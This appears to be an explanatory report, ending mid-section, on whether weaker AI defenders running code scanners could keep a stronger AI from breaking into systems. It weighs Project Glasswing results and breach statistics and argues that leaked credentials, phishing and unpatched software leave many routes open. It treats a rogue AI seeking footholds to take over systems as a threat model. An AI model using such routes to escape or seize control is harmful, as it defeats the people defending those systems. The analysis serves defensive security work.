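# Ways into computer systems that code scanning does not close, and whether AI defenders could deny them to a stronger AI

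## The claim that AI defenders can keep a stronger AI out, and what code scanning covers

An intrusion begins with a foothold, a first working access to someone else's computer system from which the intruder can try to go further. Some footholds come from a code flaw, a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do what its owner did not intend. An intruder can also get in without any programming mistake, by logging in with a leaked password, reading files from a cloud storage service whose owner left it open to the internet, or phoning an employee and talking them into resetting an account. A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider could try to enter it or take data from it.

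AI models have recently become very good at one part of this work, finding flaws in code. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it held back from general release. Its researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directed it to. Defenders can use the same skill to look for flaws first and repair them. This matters to one argument for optimism about advanced AI, which holds that many AIs, each slightly weaker than the strongest AI, could deny it the flaws it would need to break in.

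### The argument and who makes it

In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. A stronger AI that means to take over systems it does not control needs footholds in them.
2. Footholds come from code flaws.
3. Near-peer defenders, meaning AIs somewhat less capable than the strongest one that protect systems against it, find most of the same flaws first.
4. So footholds are scarce, and the stronger AI stays out.

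Much depends on step 2. Even if defenders removed every flaw from every program, an AI with a stolen administrator's password could still log in. If a large share of footholds come from outside the code, fixing all the code would still leave the strongest AI with plenty of ways in.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published a detailed version of the argument in July 2025. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) answers a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a superhuman AI, Consensus-1, kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Buterin objects that in the scenario the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He proposes countermeasures including air filtering and fast detection of new viruses, but grants that none of them work if Consensus-1 can hack every other country's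 defences and switch them off at once.

He answers that the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favours defence. If good AI bug-finders and tools for formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) are openly available, developers will run them on every change and find the bugs before release. He also counts on sandboxing, which confines a program so that an intruder who exploits a flaw in it gains little. He concedes that in the short term an attacker with sole access to a superintelligent bug-finder would find many bugs, and that he is more optimistic than most security experts.

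Buterin accepts that two kinds of bug will survive even so. Some will arise because human intentions are complicated, and the hard part is working out what the owner wanted. Others will persist in components that nobody treats as security-critical, because companies will use their gains to write more software. He thinks neither kind affects whether an attacker can get "root access to the thing keeping us alive". But an intruder with the administrator's password also has root access, even if the software has no bugs. Buterin's cybersecurity passage covers software bugs and verifiable hardware, but not stolen passwords or cloud settings. He treats deception separately, as a problem of mass persuasion, and proposes that people run local AIs, loyal to them, that check what they see online.

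He says all this depends on no actor getting very far ahead. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he explained that the size of the lead depends on how AI capability grows. If capability grows as e^(gt) and the defender trails by a fixed time d, the leader's capability is always e^(gd) times the defender's. If growth is faster than exponential, the same delay produces an ever larger ratio, and a sudden leap by one developer is worse still.

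Carlini and colleagues make a narrower claim, about software in general and not about a rogue AI. They compare AI models to fuzzers, tools that feed a program random inputs and watch for crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security researchers had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues write that the same should happen with language models "eventually", though attackers could gain in the short term. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, goes further, arguing that AI could end the era of zero-days (code flaws for which no fix exists yet), according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* is more cautious. It accepts that defenders will benefit too, but treats the eventual balance between attackers and defenders as unknown.

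### What a code scanner reads and returns

Conventional scanners search source code for known bad patterns, or run a program and watch for crashes, as a fuzzer does. An AI scanner reads the code more like a human reviewer. Carlini and colleagues describe putting a program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off computing environment with no connection to the internet or other systems. The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain a flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that handles raw data from the internet may get a 5. Separate copies of the model then take one file each, starting with the highest rated. Each copy reads the code for possible flaws, runs the program to test whether they are real, and reports either that it found no bug or how to reproduce the bug, with a working demonstration. A final copy reviews the reports and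 removes the trivial ones.

This can find weaknesses that older methods miss. The model found one dating from 2010 in FFmpeg, a video-processing library that researchers have fuzzed for years. Every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old bug that lets a remote attacker crash the machine.

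Commercial scanners return much the same information. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Security for AI Vulnerability Scanning*, Claude Security, which Anthropic sells to businesses, traces how data moves between files and reports its confidence in each finding, along with the severity, likely impact and patch instructions.

The container holds a program but not the organisation that runs it, so a scan of this kind gives no information about the organisation's employees, their passwords or its cloud accounts.

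### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing is the largest public trial of step 3 so far. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 with Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other partners to secure critical software before models like Mythos Preview become common (Anthropic, 2026). The project has two streams, which press accounts tend to conflate.

In the first stream, partners scan their own software. According to the May progress report, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. The report doesn't give a total for how many the partners fixed. In the second stream, Anthropic scans open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. It publishes running totals for these projects. The programmer Coopersmith copied the totals for 22 May to a security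 mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). Anthropic (2026) last updated its running totals on 2 November.

| Open-source stream | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

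Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates by November and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. That rate is slightly inflated because it includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, as the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) shows. "Patched" means only that the maintainer has released a fix, so systems remain vulnerable until the people who run the software install it.

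Flaws have become much easier to find but not to fix. Anthropic wrote in May that serious bugs took two weeks on average to patch and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. In October it launched a service that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves, which shifts the work to them rather than eliminating it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, reviewed 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six were of low severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

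Organisations that own their code fix flaws much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, and users of Claude Security patched over 2,100 in the product's first three weeks.

Critics have mostly objected to the gap between finding flaws and fixing them. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that outsiders could not check the data. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told IT Brew, in *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings*, that operators of critical infrastructure find patching especially hard, and that how much organisations with fewer resources will gain is an open question.

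In the harshest count, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard reported 629. The ledger lists only part of the findings, which may explain some of the difference. Garrity also tracked 442 published vulnerabilities that he credits to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. He takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. He may be right, but fixing flaws early would also keep the number low, and most of the findings are still secret. He also appears to misread the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as flaws that someone else found first. Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of its own findings.

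VulnCheck sells intelligence about vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells a scanner, so both have a commercial interest in how people read these numbers. Their dispute is also only about code. Anthropic's own May report acknowledged that securing code is not enough. It advised organisations to harden default settings, require multi-factor login and keep full logs, because these controls help whether or not a particular patch arrives in time.

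### Where the code ends

One bug that Glasswing found is a clear example of a code flaw. Ghost, a publishing platform for websites, let visitors read anything in a site's database without logging in. Garrity lists this bug as one of two that were exploited. The mistake was in the program's code, so changing the code removes it.

Suppose a hospital runs its public website on Ghost and has installed the fix. An administrator keeps the database password in a spreadsheet on a shared drive. The nightly backups go to a storage bucket, a cloud folder with its own web address, which someone has set to public. The backup script runs under a machine account, an identity used by a program rather than a person, and anyone who obtains the account's key can also delete servers and create new users. The help desk will reset a doctor's login for any caller who sounds harried and knows the doctor's date of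 birth. A perfect scan of Ghost's source code would find none of these weaknesses, because every program involved works as written.

Code scanning only partly covers leaked passwords and access keys. Developers sometimes paste them into source code, where a scanner can spot them. Deleting the line isn't enough, because the key still works and remains in older versions of the file. Somebody has to cancel the key with the service that issued it. A source code scanner also can't detect the same key in a chat message or on a laptop.

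The other blurred case is infrastructure as code. Many companies describe their cloud set-up in text files, which a tool uses to build the servers, storage and permissions. A scanner can read such a file and flag a storage bucket that it declares public. It cannot detect a bucket that an engineer made public by hand without changing the file. It also cannot always determine whether "public" is an error, since a hospital wants its press photographs to be public but not its X-rays. This is Buterin's first exception, a flaw that depends on what the owner meant, and here it directly affects whether an outsider gets in.

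### Three questions for every route

How far near-peer defenders can close an entry route (the kind of weakness by which an intrusion begins) depends on the answers to three questions:

1. Can a defender's AI see the weakness?
2. Can the defender fix it without another person's decision?
3. Does a more capable attacker do better by this route than a less capable one?

For code flaws, the answer to the first question is largely yes, and Glasswing is good evidence. The answer to the second depends on who owns the code. Mozilla can ship its own fix, but a hospital that runs open-source software has to wait for a maintainer to release one and then install the update.

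The third question determines how much it matters that the defender is weaker than the attacker. A leaked password works equally well for any attacker, so greater capability doesn't help once the attacker has it, and the defender's skill at reading code doesn't make the password less useful. Greater capability helps a lot with exploiting code flaws. Carlini and colleagues had two models try to turn known Firefox flaws into working attacks. Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, announced two months later, produced 181 working exploits.

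That result is less bad for defenders than it looks, because Opus 4.6 had found those flaws itself and Mozilla had already patched them. A defender can fix a bug without being able to exploit it. The discovery figures are more worrying. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 as it had found with Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148. Differences in effort between the two searches may explain some of the gap, but it suggests that a defender one model behind can miss most of the flaws the leading model finds.

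Anthropic's more recent experience suggests the opposite. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that the company has concluded that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Step 3 depends on this overlap, but it also means that attackers can find the same bugs before they are fixed. Anthropic will therefore give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix serious flaws that it reports from January 2027.

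## Counting how real intrusions begin

Step 2 of the optimistic argument is that footholds come from code flaws. If so, records of past intrusions should show it. Two annual reports count entry routes across large numbers of victims. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Verizon, an American telecoms company, counts an incident as a breach only if someone definitely obtained data without permission. It collects cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, law enforcement agencies and insurers. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on over 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, the part of Google that organisations call in after a break-in.

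Their categories match only roughly. Phishing messages lure people into clicking a link or typing in a password. In voice phishing, a caller talks someone into giving access. Verizon's nearest category to voice phishing is pretexting, a live exchange by voice, text or email that is built on an invented story. Ransomware is software that locks the victim's data until the victim pays.

| How the intrusion began | Verizon, breaches | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases | Mandiant, ransomware cases |
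|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited code flaw | 31% | 32% | 6% | 27% |
| Phishing by email or other message | 16% | 6% | 15% | – |
| Voice phishing or pretexting | 6% | 11% | 23% | – |
| Stolen or abused credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% | 10% |
| Guessed passwords | – | – | – | 20% |
| Foothold taken over from another intruder | – | 10% | – | 30% |
| Malicious or compromised website | – | 8% | – | 10% |
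| Compromised supplier | – | 5% | 17% | – |
| Insider | left out | 6% | 14% | – |
| Everything else | 34% | 13% | 9% | 3% |

A dash marks a route with no separate figure.

Exploited code flaws are the most common way in, according to both general counts. They have led Mandiant's count for six years running, but in Verizon's count a year earlier they were at 20%, behind credential abuse at 22%. This is evidence against the simplest criticism of code scanning, that fixing code addresses the wrong problem because intruders mostly rely on stolen passwords and gullible employees. The optimistic argument may have other flaws, but AI bug-finding does target the most common route.

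In Mandiant's general count, 32% of cases began with an exploited flaw, which is still less than half. Another 32% began with voice phishing, email phishing, stolen credentials or an insider, none of which requires a flaw in the victim's software. The remaining 36% could have begun either way. When one intruder takes over another's foothold, Mandiant's category doesn't show how the earlier intruder got in, and a compromised supplier may have had a code flaw or a careless administrator. Mandiant also counts an exploit only if the flaw has a CVE identifier, its number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. It puts SQL injection, which exploits a coding mistake in how a program passes text to its database, under "everything else".

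Verizon's figures are similar, with 31% of footholds gained through exploits, 35% through phishing, pretexting and credential abuse, and 34% through other means. So step 2 is false as a general statement. Code flaws account for at least three in ten of the footholds in these counts, and possibly many more.

### First step or any step

The Verizon report gives two figures for credential abuse. It was the first step in 13% of breaches, the figure in the table, and appeared at some stage in 39%, more than any other route. News stories sometimes give the 39% figure.

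Suppose an intruder exploits a flaw in a web server, finds an administrator's password there and uses it to log in to the rest of the network. This breach appears only under exploits in a count of first steps, but under both exploits and credentials in a count of all steps. Exploits were the first step in 31% of breaches and a step at any point in 32%, although the two figures cover slightly different sets of breaches. Intruders evidently use code flaws mainly to get in, and credentials both to get in and to go further.

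The first-step figure is the right one for judging whether defenders can keep intruders out. The 39% is evidence about how far intruders can go once they are inside, and quoting it as the share of break-ins that start with a password overstates the case against code scanning.

Relabelling also explains part of the fall in credential abuse since last year, from 22% to 13%. In 2026 Verizon added pretexting to its list of entry routes, which took in some cases it would previously have counted as credential abuse. Under the old method the figure would have been 16%, so the new label accounts for three of the nine points. The rest of the fall is probably real. Mandiant also found a fall in stolen credentials, from 16% to 9%, though it redrew some of its categories too.

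### Which cases the counts include

Mandiant calculates its percentages only from investigations in which it could identify the route. Verizon uses about 20,000 of the roughly 22,600 breaches it collected, which is nearly all of those that did not involve an employee's error or misuse of access. It would be surprising if investigators had established the route in every one, so some of the 34% in "everything else" are probably breaches whose route nobody could classify. If that were true of the whole 34%, exploits would make up 31 of the remaining 66 percentage points, or 47% of the breaches with a classified route.

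Leaving out errors has the opposite effect, because it removes breaches caused by misconfigurations, settings that expose more than the owner intends even though the program works as written. The hospital's public storage bucket would be one. If Verizon put the errors and misuse back, the exploit share would drop from 31% to about 27%. That would overcorrect, because the errors also include emails to the wrong person and lost laptops, which aren't intrusions. But the number of open databases in the collection is probably too low as well. Security researchers find most of the ones that become known, and Verizon doesn't know how often an attacker had already copied the data.

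The largest difference in the table is between cloud cases and everything else. Exploits fall from 32% to 6% in cloud cases, where voice phishing leads at 23%. A likely reason is that the cloud provider maintains and patches much of the software, while the customer usually manages accounts and permissions. An intruder who talks an employee into handing over a login can read the data without attacking any program. For an organisation that keeps nearly everything with cloud providers, the 6% is a better guide than the 32%. The 6% still depends on the providers' code staying secure, so it doesn't show that code has stopped mattering.

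How intrusions begin also varies with the type of victim. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) gives exploits as 38% of first steps in manufacturing, 34% in education, 22% in finance and 20% in healthcare. Verizon warns that reporting rules and sample sizes vary between industries, so the exact gaps are not very reliable. But they are wide enough that a different mix of victims would change the overall figure.

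The close agreement between 31% and 32% is therefore partly luck. Ransomware features in 48% of Verizon's breaches but only 13% of Mandiant's investigations. Phishing by email and other messages has held steady at 16% in Verizon's data, but has fallen in Mandiant's from 22% in 2022 to 6%. Kutscher (2026), summarising the Mandiant findings for Google in *M-Trends 2026*, credits better automated filtering. Organisations that can afford Mandiant may well have better filters than the average victim in Verizon's much broader collection, which would explain why only Mandiant's figure fell.

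The rise in Verizon's figure from 20% to 31% needs the same caution, because some of it may come from new data sources. The previous report covered 12,195 breaches, according to ASIS International, so the collection has nearly doubled. Verizon says it has added contributors and now gathers data in bulk from large public extortion and espionage campaigns. A single flaw in widely used software can give one gang hundreds of victims, and each counts as a breach that began with an exploit.

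The claim that this is a historic first is also doubtful. Verizon (2026) said in its press release that exploits had overtaken stolen credentials for the first time in 19 years of reports, but in the report itself it says only that its researchers have tracked entry routes "for a few years now". Still, exploits have led in Mandiant's separate figures since well before they led in Verizon's, so their lead doesn't depend on one company's change of sources.

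### Unknown flaws and unpatched ones

The exploits in these tables include both attacks on zero-days and attacks on flaws that had a fix the victim hadn't installed. The difference matters a lot to the optimistic argument, because AI scanning helps with flaws that defenders haven't found, and finding a flaw again achieves nothing if a fix already exists.

There is good evidence that zero-days matter. The three flaws that Mandiant met most often in 2025, in business software from SAP and Oracle and in Microsoft's SharePoint document server, all appear to have begun as zero-days. Kutscher gives an estimated mean time to exploit of minus seven days, meaning that attackers start on average a week before the patch comes out. But a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could lower that mean a lot, so it doesn't follow that most exploited flaws are zero-days. Verizon cites an analysis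 in which attackers had used 29% of known exploited flaws before public disclosure and the rest only afterwards.

Attackers can keep using a flaw for years. The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, which had 1,526 entries in February 2026. One of Verizon's research partners detected exploitation of 991 of them over the previous twelve months. It saw activity against nearly half of those on an average of 96% of days, and four-fifths of this group dated from before 2024. Criminals who sell access to company networks were still offering entry through two sets of flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail server two to three years after the flaws became public.

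Attackers often exploit the same flaw both before and after it is patched. At least four groups were probably exploiting the SAP flaw before SAP released a patch in April 2025. Mandiant's colleagues at Google then tracked six more groups that exploited it after the patch. An AI that had found the flaw in 2024 might have stopped the first four groups, provided that SAP's customers installed the fix. The other six attacked systems whose owners had not yet installed the available patch. None of these figures counts breaches, so we can't use them to work out how much of the 31% comes from zero-days.

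The figures for patching are much more reliable. Verizon examined scans from more than 13,000 organisations and checked whether they had patched the flaws on CISA's list.

| Flaws on CISA's list | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Not fixed at all | 12% | 16% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| Listed flaws to patch in the median organisation | 11 | 16 |
| Instances still open 28 days after detection | 27% | 35% |

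The last row comes from a separate set of more than a billion scan records, in which each instance is one flaw on one system. The median of 43 days makes the organisations look faster than they were, because it can cover only the 26% of listed flaws that were fully fixed. For the other 74%, some or all of the affected machines were still open to attack.

Attackers are already using these flaws, and CISA, a government agency, has publicly listed them. Verizon blames volume more than neglect. The scan records contain almost eight times as many instances for 2025 as for 2022. Organisations fixed 63.7 million instances before CISA listed the flaw, 30% more than the year before, and still fell behind. In every year from 2022 to 2025, between 60% and 70% of instances were still open a week after detection. Verizon's researchers suggest that this may be close to a natural limit on patching speed.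 It looks more like a limit on the way people patch now, and AI that tests and installs updates might raise it.

CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) likewise reports that the researchers attribute the rise in exploits more to slow patching than to attackers' use of AI. If they are right, the rise in exploits, the leading way in, is little evidence of a shortage of bug-finders.

#### Why a fix in the source leaves old copies exposed

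The hospital's copy of Ghost remains vulnerable until an administrator installs the new version. Publishing the fix can temporarily increase the risk of attack, because attackers can compare the two versions and work out how to exploit the old one.

Administrators may delay an update because it can break other software or take a service offline at a bad moment, and Verizon accepts that some organisations may leave particular machines unpatched on purpose. Some equipment has no update to install. In its scans, Verizon found between 45,000 and 50,000 wireless modems that had reached the end of their supported life and whose management pages were open to the internet. Mining, energy and utility companies use such devices to connect remote sites. Replacing them is hard, so Verizon recommends isolating them from the rest of the network in the meantime.

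Like a leaked password, a flaw with a published exploit is as useful to a weak attacker as to a strong one. Installing the update or shielding the machine helps against both. More AI scanning means more updates to install, and Verizon advises organisations to prepare for a large number of them. Project Glasswing's bottleneck has so far been the maintainers, but Verizon's figures point to a later one, which is installing the fixes that maintainers release.

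This delay largely disappears when the developer also runs the software, because one update to an online service fixes it for every customer. AI bug-finding should therefore do the most good in hosted services and programs that update themselves, and the least in the old equipment that many hospitals and utilities depend on.

### Reading human break-ins as a guide to a stronger AI

The 31% figure does not measure the chance that an attacker will use a code flaw, because Verizon's collection includes a breach only if the attack succeeded, somebody noticed it and a contributor learned of it. In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue warns against turning its percentages into probabilities.

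A route's share of intrusions therefore depends on how well defenders guard it as well as on how often attackers try it. Email phishing makes up only 6% of Mandiant's cases, yet Mandiant finds that attackers still use it consistently. If AI scanning worked very well, the share of exploits would fall in the same way, but that would not show that code flaws had never mattered much.

The counts probably under-represent the most skilled intruders too. Kutscher describes spies who plant a hidden program called BRICKSTORM on network equipment and stay for nearly 400 days. Organisations often keep logs for only 90 days, so the evidence of how the spies got in is gone by the time anyone notices them, and the case can't be included in a count of identified routes. These patient, well-equipped groups are the nearest human equivalent to a stronger AI, so the counts are likely to be least reliable for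 the attackers most relevant to this report.

The cases in both reports also predate the current models. Verizon's end in October 2025 and Mandiant's in December, months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Mandiant saw attackers using AI to speed up their work, but it does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

The figures mostly reflect the methods that human criminals found cheapest. Verizon found that an ordinary user's login to a company network typically sells for around $700, and an administrator's for around $1,300. At those prices, few criminals have much reason to spend weeks looking for a new flaw. AI could change that. The Mythos Preview runs on OpenBSD cost less than $1,000 per finding, although most such findings would not be enough to break in. The same AI could also make convincing phone calls to every employee of a company at once. Finding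 flaws and deceiving employees would both get cheaper, and data from 2025 can't show which would get cheaper faster.

Most criminals also don't need any particular victim. They can try thousands of organisations and rob the ones where something works. A stronger AI that wanted control of one power grid or one laboratory could not move on to an easier target, but it could try every route into that one. Assessing that threat requires knowing how many routes are open at the same victim, which the tables don't show. They list each breach only under the route the intruder used first, so the hospital would appear once, however many routes it had left open. The intruder might have switched to another route if the first had been closed.

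## Leaked credentials and weak accounts

A credential is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a database password in a hospital administrator's spreadsheet. If an outsider types in that password and the patient records open, the program has worked correctly, because its developers built it to admit anyone with the right password. A formal proof of the code would only confirm that it does.

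Mandiant lists 16% of cloud cases under stolen credentials, and attackers probably also used this route in some of the cases it lists under compromised suppliers.

### What leaks, and what a second login factor stops

A password can leak when a user types it into a fake login page or reuses it on a site that criminals later breach. It can also leak through an infostealer, malicious software that copies the passwords saved on an infected computer. Criminals resell these passwords in bulk, sometimes years after the infection.

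Programs send a key, which is a long random string, with each request to another service. Keys are too hard to memorise, so developers copy them into source code, settings files and chat messages. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analyses data that malware called Shai-Hulud 2 collected from 6,943 machines used to write and build software. The data held 33,185 different secrets (passwords, keys and similar credentials), and at least 3,760 of them still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

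After a login, a website gives the user's browser a session cookie, a short piece of data that the browser sends back with each request so that the user doesn't have to log in again. Infostealers can copy these cookies too. A thief who loads a stolen cookie into another browser can often continue the session until it expires or the site ends it.

An access token does a similar job for a supplier's application. Suppose a sales team lets a chatbot company's software read its customer database. The database service issues the software a token, usually under a standard called OAuth, and the software presents the token whenever it needs data. The chatbot company holds tokens for all its clients, so one break-in there can expose every client's data, even if the clients protected their own passwords well.

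A second login factor is a further proof of identity, such as a code from a phone app. It stops a thief who has only the password. It usually does nothing against a stolen cookie or access token, because the service accepts these without a new login. It doesn't protect a program's key either, because programs such as backup scripts run with nobody there to type in a code. A caller or a fake website can also trick a user into giving up the code along with the password.

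Phishing-resistant login fixes the last of these problems by tying the login to a device and to the real site. The device uses a stored secret key to sign a fresh challenge from the site, and the signature is valid only for that site's address, so a user on a fake page has no reusable code to hand over. Passkeys, which many phones and browsers now support, work this way. But an attacker can still steal the cookie the site issues after login, and a help desk can undo the protection by resetting logins for callers who sound plausible.

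### Finding a leaked key does not cancel it

GitGuardian monitors GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, and found 28.65 million new secrets in public commits (saved batches of code changes) in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Some of its detectors match the known formats of particular services' keys, and others look for random-looking strings in suspicious contexts. GitGuardian runs an extra check on matches from detectors prone to false alarms, but counts matches from the more precise ones directly. The total therefore counts strings that are very likely secrets, but nobody has tested them all to see if they work.

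GitGuardian sells secret detection, so it benefits when the problem looks large. But by its own figures, public commits grew by 43% in the same year, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. Developers seem to have become slightly more careful with the code they publish.

In January 2026, GitGuardian retested leaked keys that it had confirmed as working in 2022, and over 64% still worked, compared with nearly 70% a year earlier. It doesn't say how many keys it tested. GitGuardian estimates that about a tenth of working secrets do little harm because they open test systems or trivial data. Owners may have left some of these alone on purpose, but that can hardly explain most of the 64%.

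Later leaks follow the same pattern. GitGuardian found that 66% of secrets leaked in 2023 still worked, compared with 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025. These are different sets of keys, so the comparison is rough, but owners appear to cancel about a quarter of leaked keys fairly soon and very few after that.

Many of the owners had probably been warned. GitGuardian emails developers free of charge when it spots a secret in their public code, and it sent 2.5 million of these alerts in 2025. In step 3 of the optimistic argument, defenders find most weaknesses before the attacker does. Defenders' tools did find these weaknesses, in many cases years ago, but an attacker could still use them.

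Secrets also leak outside code, where code scanning would miss them. Among the incidents that GitGuardian's customers found inside their own organisations, 28% involved secrets that were only in tools such as the chat service Slack or the ticketing system Jira, and another 4% involved secrets in both code and these tools. GitGuardian rates 57% of the incidents found only in these tools as critical, compared with 44% of those found only in code.

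### Why owners leave leaked keys working

Cancelling a key takes a few clicks. Replacing it is harder, because deleting the old key too early breaks any application that still uses it. Google advises developers to create a new key, update the application, check that it works and only then disable the old one.

At the hospital, the administrator would have to update the backup script before cancelling the key. A contractor who has since left may also have used the key three years ago to set up a monthly report that still runs. If the administrator cancels the key without updating either, the backups might fail that night and the report at the end of the month. GitGuardian describes keys copied into several projects, built into packaged software and shared with outside companies. Unless the owner can list every copy, they can't predict what will stop working when the key is cancelled.

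The administrator also has an incentive to wait. Everyone will know whom to blame if cancelling the key breaks the backups, whereas a thief might never find the key if it is left active, or might use it without anyone tracing the misuse back to it.

Even an owner who is willing to fix an unsafe key may be unable to identify it. In a forum post, *Email about "Secure your Gemini API access by Jun 19, 2026" seems wrong*, a developer describes receiving a warning from Google about an unsafe key and checking all of the organisation's projects without working out which key Google meant.

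In a joint study, GitGuardian and Google compared a million leaked private keys with public records of website certificates, which prove to a browser that a site is genuine. They found that 2,600 certificates with leaked keys were still valid in September 2025. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 emails to 600 organisations, and fewer than 10% responded. The researchers then went to the certificate authorities, the bodies that issue certificates, which revoked all of the affected certificates. Detection was equally good in both attempts, but the second worked because the issuers could act without waiting for the owners.

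### The Snowflake thefts

Snowflake runs a cloud service where companies store and analyse data. In 2024 a criminal group, which Mandiant calls UNC5537, logged in to Snowflake customers' accounts, copied their data and demanded money for it. About 165 organisations may have been exposed, according to iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments*. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Ticketmaster and the loan marketplace LendingTree were among the affected customers.

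The group probably compiled its list of passwords from infostealer data circulating among criminals. According to Mandiant's findings in SecurityWeek, most of the passwords it used had leaked this way, some as early as 2020, and about 80% of the accounts had credentials that had leaked before. Some of the passwords came from contractors who used the same computer for work and personal activities.

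The accounts had no second factor, so a correct username and password were enough to log in. Their owners hadn't changed the leaked passwords or set up a network allow list, which would have limited logins to approved internet addresses. Any one of these measures could have stopped many of the thefts. Mandiant traced every case it handled to customers' credentials and found no evidence of a breach of Snowflake's own systems, according to a summary by the Thai government agency ETDA. Mandiant also judged that the group's techniques were not particularly novel or sophisticated.

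A perfect scan of Snowflake's code would therefore have made no difference. But Snowflake had allowed customers to log in with a password alone, and only Snowflake could change that for everyone. In 2024 it announced that it would block such logins by November 2025. According to Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins*, it later moved the final stage to August 2026 and then to October 2026, more than two years after the thefts. Customers had complained that the original timetable was too complex. Snowflake's *Strong Authentication Hub (Preview)* (2026) also lets customers extend the deadlines.

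Requiring a second factor is difficult partly because programs log in to Snowflake too, and some business software can't handle one. Snowflake introduced access tokens that such software can use in place of a password. Customers can switch to tokens without rebuilding their software, but tokens, like passwords, can leak.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

The Snowflake thieves needed a password for each victim, but a year later another group reached hundreds of companies through one supplier. The supplier, Salesloft, makes software for sales teams and owned an AI chat agent called Drift. Many customers had connected Drift to their accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep client records, and Drift held an access token for each connection.

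Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported for Google, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that thieves obtained these tokens and used them from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August. The thieves counted the records in a company's account, then exported them in bulk, including users' details and support cases. Google knew of over 700 organisations that might have been affected, according to The Hacker News (2025).

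Salesforce's core platform gave the data to whoever presented a valid token, as its developers intended. It had no flaw for the thieves to exploit. They never had to log in as an employee, so a second factor on employees' accounts wouldn't have helped.

The thieves seem to have mainly wanted more credentials. They searched the stolen records for Amazon cloud keys, passwords and Snowflake tokens, which people had presumably pasted into support cases and notes. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every Drift token, which closed the Salesforce route for all customers at once. But that didn't cancel the credentials inside the stolen records. Each company had to search its own data for them and replace them one by one, which takes time.

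GitGuardian describes a similar danger at consulting firms, which hold credentials for many clients. In October 2025 a criminal group took 570 gigabytes of data from a server used by consultants at the software company Red Hat, affecting about 800 organisations. The data included clients' keys and descriptions of their networks. The group claimed to have used these to get into some clients' systems, although its word is weak evidence.

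### Google keys that became secret after publication

In both thefts the credentials were supposed to be secret. But for more than a decade, Google told developers that certain keys were safe to publish. A website that showed a Google map had the key in its page, where any visitor could read it. Google used the key only to identify which project to bill.

Then Google launched its Gemini AI models. If a developer switched on Gemini for a project, the project's existing unrestricted keys could access it too, including a map key that had been on a public web page for years. Anyone who copied the key could run up charges and possibly read files the project's owner had uploaded to Gemini. Google didn't warn the owners, according to Leon in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*.

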